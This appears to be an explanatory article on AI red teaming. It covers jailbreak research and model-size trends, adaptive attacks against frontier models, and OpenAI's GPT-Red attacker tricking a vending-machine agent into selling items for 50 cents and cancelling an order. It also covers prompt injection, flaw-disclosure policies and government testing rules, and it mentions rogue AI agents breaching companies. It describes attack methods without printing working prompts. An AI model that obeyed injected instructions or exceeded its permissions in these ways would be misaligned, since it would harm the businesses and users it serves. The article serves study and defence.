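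The work can be distressing because testers have to read the material they provoke. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers need mental health support and the ability to stop when necessary. Siva Kumar had already joined academics and researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI in proposing a workshop on the subject. In the proposal, *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) compare testers with content moderators, some of whom have suffered psychological harm from repeated exposure to such material. They also ask how companies choose testers and what blind spots result, which is hard to study because non-disclosure agreements often hide the work. The proposal contains no measurements of testers' health.

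Two of its co-authors, Gray and Suh, called in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) for computer scientists and social scientists to study this work together. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same comparison with content moderation and argues that automation should support testers' judgement and skill instead of replacing them.

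### Whether larger models are easier to jailbreak

In his column, Siva Kumar wrote that his team had found larger models easier to jailbreak. He attributed this to extensive training on human feedback, which makes them more likely to follow instructions, including a jailbreaker's. The paper reports only that larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, and says this may make them more susceptible to jailbreaks. Neither source gives success rates.

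Some research suggests he is right. *SoK* (2025), a security analysis of GPT and DeepSeek models, reports that larger models were more exposed to gradient-based attacks, though less so where safety training was strong. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an attack that plants text in a model's reasoning and reports that the smallest model in each family resisted it best.

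A broader study found the opposite. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings, using methods that imitate human testers. They measured capability by score on a broad academic test. More capable models were better attackers but harder targets, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks better than their scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

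By 2026 the evidence did not show that larger models were generally more or less vulnerable to attack than smaller ones. *JailBound* (2026) reports that in three model families, a mid-sized model was more vulnerable than both smaller and larger ones. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), which covers seven models, the larger ones tended to resist better, but with so few models the trend could easily be chance. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but only 18% of the time against a Llama model with 8 billion. Size therefore seems to matter less than how the developer trained the model.

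Siva Kumar's explanation could still be right for the models his team tested, since a model that follows instructions well but has weak safety training would be easy to misuse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a separate reason to worry about the most capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they found that these models lose less of their ability than weaker ones when jailbroken.

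### Whether optimised attacks matter

The advice to start with simple attacks has held up in some respects but not others. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a reply as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply as harmful.

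Fixed disguises, including the kind of role-play Siva Kumar saw throughout the forums, almost always failed. They worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies succeeded far more often. In the most successful method, an attacking model tried several versions of a request and developed the promising ones. This method succeeded on 8.5% of requests against Opus 4.8, 5.0% against Fable 5 and 8.8% against Fable 5.1.

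The successful attacks were a form of optimisation, but they did not use gradients or need access to the model's internal workings. PyRIT already included this method in 2025. The paper's lesson "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system" therefore holds up well when read narrowly. A broader reading, that attackers can rely on tricks copied from a forum, no longer fits these models. Persuasion still sometimes worked at the first attempt, on 7.6% of requests against Fable 5.1 and 0.4% against Fable 5. Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of that gap, and did not test the extra filters that companies place around their products.

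The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also suggests that easy attacks are becoming less effective against the best-protected models. For some kinds of malicious request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Its testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they examined.

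Franco's results also show the value of a fixed test. Franco put the same requests to successive models and found that Fable 5.1 was worse than Fable 5 overall but better at resisting the adaptive attack on requests that endanger children. A red team that started fresh with each release might not have noticed either change. Franco's design uses a benchmark's fixed list of goals but gives the attacker a red team's freedom to choose its methods, so the two approaches are easier to combine than the paper's contrast between them suggests.

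### When AI does the attacking

Siva Kumar wrote in his column that AI red teaming needed human expertise "more than ever". OpenAI has since trained an AI system, GPT-Red, to do much of the attacking. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026), the system was trained against other models. It was rewarded for making them fail, for instance through a successful prompt injection, and they were rewarded for resisting and finishing their task.

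OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red teamers attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not seen in training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order another expensive item to sell at the same price, and cancel a customer's order. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, using more than people could have written. The Sol version of GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

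People are therefore no longer the best at finding prompt injections, at least in tests like these. Panfilov and colleagues had predicted something similar, reasoning that human ability stays roughly fixed while models improve. But OpenAI says it will continue human and outside red teaming.

Most of Siva Kumar's reasons for needing people concern judgement, which GPT-Red's results do not measure. In each scenario, OpenAI specified beforehand what the attacker could control and what counted as success. It is easy to check whether a vending machine has sold something for 50 cents, but harder to say whether a chatbot's reply made a grieving person feel worse. AI judges disagree even about less subtle cases. When Franco's five judge models assessed the same 6,840 suspect replies, one rated 66.5% harmful and another 20%.

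People also decide what an automated attacker looks for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions varied widely in length, detail and subject. They then rewrote instructions from five real exercises to name different harms at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. They had the same attacking model use these versions against five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

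The most general instructions led to harmful replies 18.3% of the time, the middle level 16.1% and the most specific 17.3%. Naming one particular danger reduced the rate from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm but raised it from 20.7% to 22.7% for psychological harm. Instructions with examples led to harmful replies 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% for those without, which fits Siva Kumar's request for examples and seed prompts. But the examples came with particular source instructions, so something else about those instructions may explain the difference.

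The study's results are mixed for a team that works back from specific harms, because such a team gives itself narrow instructions, and on some subjects attacks with narrow instructions succeeded less often. A lower success rate may be worth accepting if the failures are more serious, and human experts might respond differently to narrow instructions than the AI attackers used throughout the experiment. Feffer, Qian and colleagues point out that when any red team finds few harms of a certain kind, the result is evidence about its instructions as well as the model. Automation also does not spare people the distressing material, since the researchers had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm to check the results.

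### Testing before there is a product

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams start too late. In their view, red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, and testing something a company has already built "misses the point". They want red teaming at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who might suffer if the product succeeded.

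They agree with Siva Kumar that too much testing concentrates on models and neglects the systems and people around them. Their criticism of timing is also less damaging to Microsoft than it first appears, because the company advised in 2023 that models be tested early and retested as products change. But even early testing requires a model, and by then its designers have already made many of the important decisions.

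Testers can attack the finished email assistant with hidden instructions, and its developers can block the ones that work. If a red team had been involved at the design stage, it could also have asked whether an assistant that reads messages from strangers should be able to show links at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a rule for such a discussion, which is to assume that a model given untrusted text can produce any output and may reveal any private information in its input. But none of their five cases describes testers questioning whether Microsoft should build a product.

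## The limits of red teaming, outside testers and government policy, 2025 to 2026

The assumption that a model given untrusted text can produce any output leads to the 2025 paper's last lesson, that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. Bullwinkel and colleagues direct this lesson at people in AI safety who treat such flaws as purely technical problems, and cite Safe Superintelligence Inc., whose founding letter expects engineering and scientific breakthroughs to solve safety. They agree that breakthroughs will help, but think it unrealistic to expect technology alone to guarantee safety.

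Siva Kumar repeated the conclusion in his SC Media column that April. He added that even if a company could guarantee that a system followed agreed rules, the rules would change over time. A CRN headline in January attributed to him the view that AI threats are "novel, but solvable", but the article does not quote him using those words.

### Why some prompt will always work

The argument rests partly on a proof by Yotam Wolf and colleagues that if a language model has any chance of producing a certain output, some sufficiently long prompt will draw it out. The proof treats the model as a blend of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part. Each sentence of a prompt that sounds more like the ill-behaved part shifts the model's predictions towards it.

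As a simplified example, suppose the odds in favour of the ill-behaved part start at one to a million, and each sentence an attacker adds is twice as likely to come from that part as from the well-behaved part. The odds double with every sentence, so they are about even after 20. If better safety training cut the starting odds a thousandfold, to one to a billion, the attacker would need about ten more sentences.

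The result shows that such a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. It also covers only the model, and a filter around the model might block the answer. Safety training and filters therefore make attacks harder but not impossible, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues treat security as a question of cost.

### Making attacks cost more than they gain

They take this idea from ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker stands to gain. If an attack works once in 100 tries and brings in $1,000, each try is worth $10 on average. A defence that raises the cost of a try to $20 will stop a thief motivated by money, although the attack still works.

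Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote that most models took little effort to jailbreak, which explained why real attackers seldom used more demanding methods. The UK AI Security Institute's later measurements show that developers can make jailbreaking harder. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red could make it easier again if criminals build their own.

The paper proposes two ways to make AI systems harder to attack. The first is the break-fix cycle, in which a red team attacks the system, developers fix the weaknesses it finds, and the red team attacks again until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 models. Because a fix can create a new weakness, the paper suggests that having attackers and defenders work together continuously may be more effective than a single round. The second is regulation, which can require companies to follow strict security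 practices and punish attackers.

Thinking about attackers in terms of cost works well for thieves, but they are only some of the people Siva Kumar wants testers to imitate. A teenager who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun is not weighing profits, and a state that wants a weapon may pay almost anything. The approach fits benign users worst, because raising the cost of asking a question does not protect a grieving person from bad advice. For these failures, the case for endless work has to rest on the column's other point, that products, users and ideas of harm keep changing.

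### Prompt injection and the buffer overflow

Bullwinkel and colleagues end by saying they expect today's prompt injections to become like the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, which still occur but which layers of defence now largely control.

A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can use it to take over the program. The Slammer worm of 2003 spread through such a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Engineers responded by preventing computers from running data as code and by placing programs at unpredictable addresses in memory. They also turned to programming languages that prevent the error altogether.

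Buffer overflows and prompt injection can both make a system treat an attacker's data as instructions. A programmer can define an overflow exactly and have the computer check every write for one, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether a sentence in an email is information or an instruction, because the model processes both as text. The paper offers no way to rule out prompt injection as some programming languages rule out overflows, and elsewhere it warns that defences can reduce the risk but cannot eliminate it.

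The comparison works better for the software around the model. An email assistant that cannot send data to strangers will not leak it that way, whatever hidden instructions it receives. Like preventing data in memory from running as code, this restriction limits the damage without anybody having to recognise the attack.

The comparison with buffer overflows is also less comforting than it sounds. Attackers were already exploiting them in 1988, so bringing them under control took decades. In CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), Tom Gillis of Cisco said that frontier models now trace odd chains of interactions in complex software that end in a memory overflow, so such flaws still exist.

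### The hackers' objection

In February 2025, a month after the paper came out, the organisers of the DEF CON convention published an almanack of findings from their August 2024 meeting. Its chapter on AI is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". DEF CON complains that security firms and policymakers promote red teaming as a way to secure AI, even though "a collection of great hacks" has not made the systems secure.

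Sven Cattell, who ran the 2023 exercise in Las Vegas and its 2024 successor, makes the longest argument. The second event was smaller and, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), "less flashy and more procedural". Nearly 500 participants looked for faults in how a model's makers had evaluated it. The organisers paid $7,850 in bounties to 48 of them, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluations before.

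Cattell, like Siva Kumar, separates red teaming from evaluations, which check only for known problems. He argues that the public cannot red team a model properly because developers rarely say clearly what the model should and should not do, and without that nobody can tell a flaw from a feature. He also doubts that any company's staff can think of everything. A small team at Microsoft, he writes, will always overlook some "use or edge case". He thinks that when governments demand red teaming, in practice they get a set of evaluations and a report.

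His remedy is to let outsiders report flaws continuously. Software companies already run disclosure programmes, and the security field has kept a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities since 1999. Goldman (2025), in *AI security risks are in the spotlight*, reported that language models had no comparable database and no way to report unexpected behaviour. Cattell wants the law to treat AI somewhat like medical devices, with a vague duty to make "best efforts" before release and detailed duties to disclose afterwards. Red teaming could count towards the best efforts, and the company would decide the details.

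Much of this agrees with Lesson 8. Cattell also expects models always to have exploitable flaws, and he wants any break to be "expensive and short lived". The "short lived" part adds to the paper's argument, because an attack that took a lot of work to find becomes easy to use once somebody posts it on a forum. How quickly a company learns of the flaw and repairs it then matters as much as how hard the flaw was to discover.

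They differ more over where to start. Siva Kumar's team works back from possible harms, whereas Cattell wants developers to begin with the uses and restrictions they intend. A company could do both. Starting from harms suits an internal team, which can investigate dangers that nobody has thought to forbid, such as automated phone scams. A programme that takes reports from outsiders needs the written statement of purpose that Cattell wants, to judge the reports against.

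### Nowhere to send the report

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, turned similar ideas into a set of proposals. Two of its co-authors, Cohen and Sherrets, summarise it in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. They want legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a central hub to share reports between companies, since a flaw in one company's model often affects others. Their employer, HackerOne, makes its money from programmes that reward outside researchers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

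Victoria Westerhoff is also an author, but Siva Kumar is not. She co-wrote the paper on 100 products, and Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* introduces her as a principal director on the company's AI Red Team. Her authorship shows that a senior member of Siva Kumar's team supported outside evaluation, though it does not commit him or Microsoft to every recommendation. The proposals also go further than the 2022 workshop he helped organise, which reached no agreement on changing coordinated disclosure.

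Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, showed how far companies were from such a system. They searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for the disclosure policies of 264 vendors, drawn from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. Of these vendors, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI risks explicitly. Only 8% of companies that develop models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science platforms.

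The policies that mentioned AI were much readier to accept some flaws than others. Piao and colleagues give these shares for how often policies treated each type as within scope:

| Type of flaw | Within scope |
|---|---|
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful or unsafe outputs | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 17% |

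These figures show that outsiders can often report security failures but often cannot report harmful outputs, though Siva Kumar's definition of red teaming covers both. Companies may have practical reasons for excluding harmful outputs, since jailbreaks are plentiful and seldom have a single fix. But when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents, they found that most of the incidents concerned unsafe content.

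Policies that mentioned AI were also more likely to promise researchers legal protection: 67% did, compared with 18% of the others. That protection matters because of the legal risk that Siva Kumar and his co-authors described in 2020. But only 48 companies had such policies, so most of the industry offered outside testers little reassurance.

### The job in 2026

In June 2026, Siva Kumar told CSO Online about a joke that everyone in AI red teaming could once fit on a 14-foot catamaran. He said that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating nation-states and other advanced attackers. His team now also regularly imitates the foul-mouthed teenager he had described to WIRED, and it includes a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist.

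His colleague Pete Bryan, the team's technical lead, explained that AI agents' failures combine ordinary software risks with newer ones because an agent can issue a refund or open a database, while a chatbot that goes wrong produces bad text. Microsoft still has separate AI and traditional red teams, but they work together more and more closely. Bryan expects the "AI" in "AI red teaming" to become redundant eventually. That would bring Microsoft close to Sinha and colleagues' view that AI red teaming is a branch of traditional red teaming, though Bryan also says his team's remit is much broader.

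In the same article, Ian Swanson of Palo Alto Networks said that companies need to test whether agents are "doing the right things". CSO Online concludes that such testing must continue while the systems are in use, which fits Lesson 8. Bozdemir reports in *DEF CON 33* that speakers at the 2025 DEF CON were already emphasising continuous evaluation over arguments about definitions.

### The External Red Team Alliance

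Siva Kumar (2026) announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. He wrote that many of the most serious failures require specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully reproduce. He argued that outside expertise was no longer a supplement to red teaming and that "in many cases, it is essential". Cattell had made much the same point about Microsoft 17 months earlier.

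Through the alliance, Microsoft has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, some studying attacks on AI and others studying how AI can help defenders. It is also building a network of specialists who will join red teaming operations when the team lacks a language or technical skill.

The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft sets no deliverables and does not tie the research to its products. The publicly reported amounts are small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports $25,000 for a lab at the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same sum for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. A lab is unlikely to depend on $25,000, which protects its independence, but the money will not pay for much testing.

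Independence also depends on who chooses the labs. A funder that selects its own outside experts may pick people who already share its view of the problem, and the announcement does not explain how Microsoft chose. Tseng came to Washington from a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she had contributed to the company's AI safety work. That does not make her research less honest, and knowing the company may help her find more.

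Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto says in the announcement that such partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but Microsoft does not say which models the labs may examine, whether they will see them before release, or how deeply they may look. The labs can presumably publish what they like, since the gifts carry no conditions. But the specialists will work on Microsoft's own operations, and the company has not said whether they may publish a flaw that it declines to fix.

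EXTRA therefore meets the critics' demand for a wider range of testers, but not their other demands. Microsoft invites the participants, whereas the disclosure system that Cattell and Longpre's group want would also be open to anyone who finds a flaw by accident.

### From a public definition to a classified test

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, along with its official definition of AI red-teaming. The companies' voluntary commitments of July 2023 were separate, so the revocation did not cancel them. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues.

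Federal policy then moved away from regulation for a time. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Trump directed agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI rules, and the White House proposed a single national standard in March 2026. Testing continued by agreement, and CIO Dive reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before release. The center announced this in May 2026 and later took the announcement down.

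On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The government then asks the developers of those models for up to 30 days' access before they release the models to a first group of "trusted partners".

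The order expressly states that it creates no mandatory licensing (Pillsbury, 2026), but events soon cast doubt on this. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models on 12 June, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval at the end of the month. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only".

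The White House settled the details of its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published the details. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, wrote that even the range of models covered was unclear.

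This is much narrower than what Siva Kumar means by red teaming. The government uses a benchmark to measure what a model could do to other people's computers, and his team distinguishes benchmarking from red teaming. Nothing public indicates that officials examine finished products, take the role of ordinary users or test again after an update. The review appears to work as a certificate that a developer obtains once for each model.

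It does have the power to hold back a release, which Microsoft's team has never been shown to have. Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model to pass it, but outsiders cannot check it for mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same agency helps write the standard and applies it. The federation recommends assessors from federally funded research centres that take no money from AI developers. OpenAI went further than the order on the day Trump signed it, calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and for independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

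### Europe and the states

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, focuses on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, whenever they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments that includes any role outside evaluators played.

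| Rule | Risks covered | Adversarial testing | After release | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Hacking ability | Classified government benchmark | Nothing published | Little; the framework is unpublished |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risks | Developer must do it and keep records | Continued risk reduction; incident reports to regulators | No general right to see the results |
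| California's act | Catastrophic risks | Developer chooses and describes its methods | Yearly review of the plan; incident reports to the state | The plan and summaries of assessments |

The European rule comes closest to Lesson 8, because it links testing to repair and continues to apply after release. California's law also requires developers to revisit their work, but a company could comply with little red teaming as long as it described its approach honestly. Both laws cover models and very large dangers. Neither duty would require a company to check whether its image generator draws every boss as a man, or how its chatbot answers somebody in distress.

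Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems came closer to addressing that kind of harm. As first passed, it let a company defend itself by showing that it had found and corrected a violation through red teaming, if the company also followed a recognised risk framework. This defence rewarded the cycle of attack and repair that Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend, and it applied to products in use. xAI sued to block the law, and Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department joined the suit, while members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.
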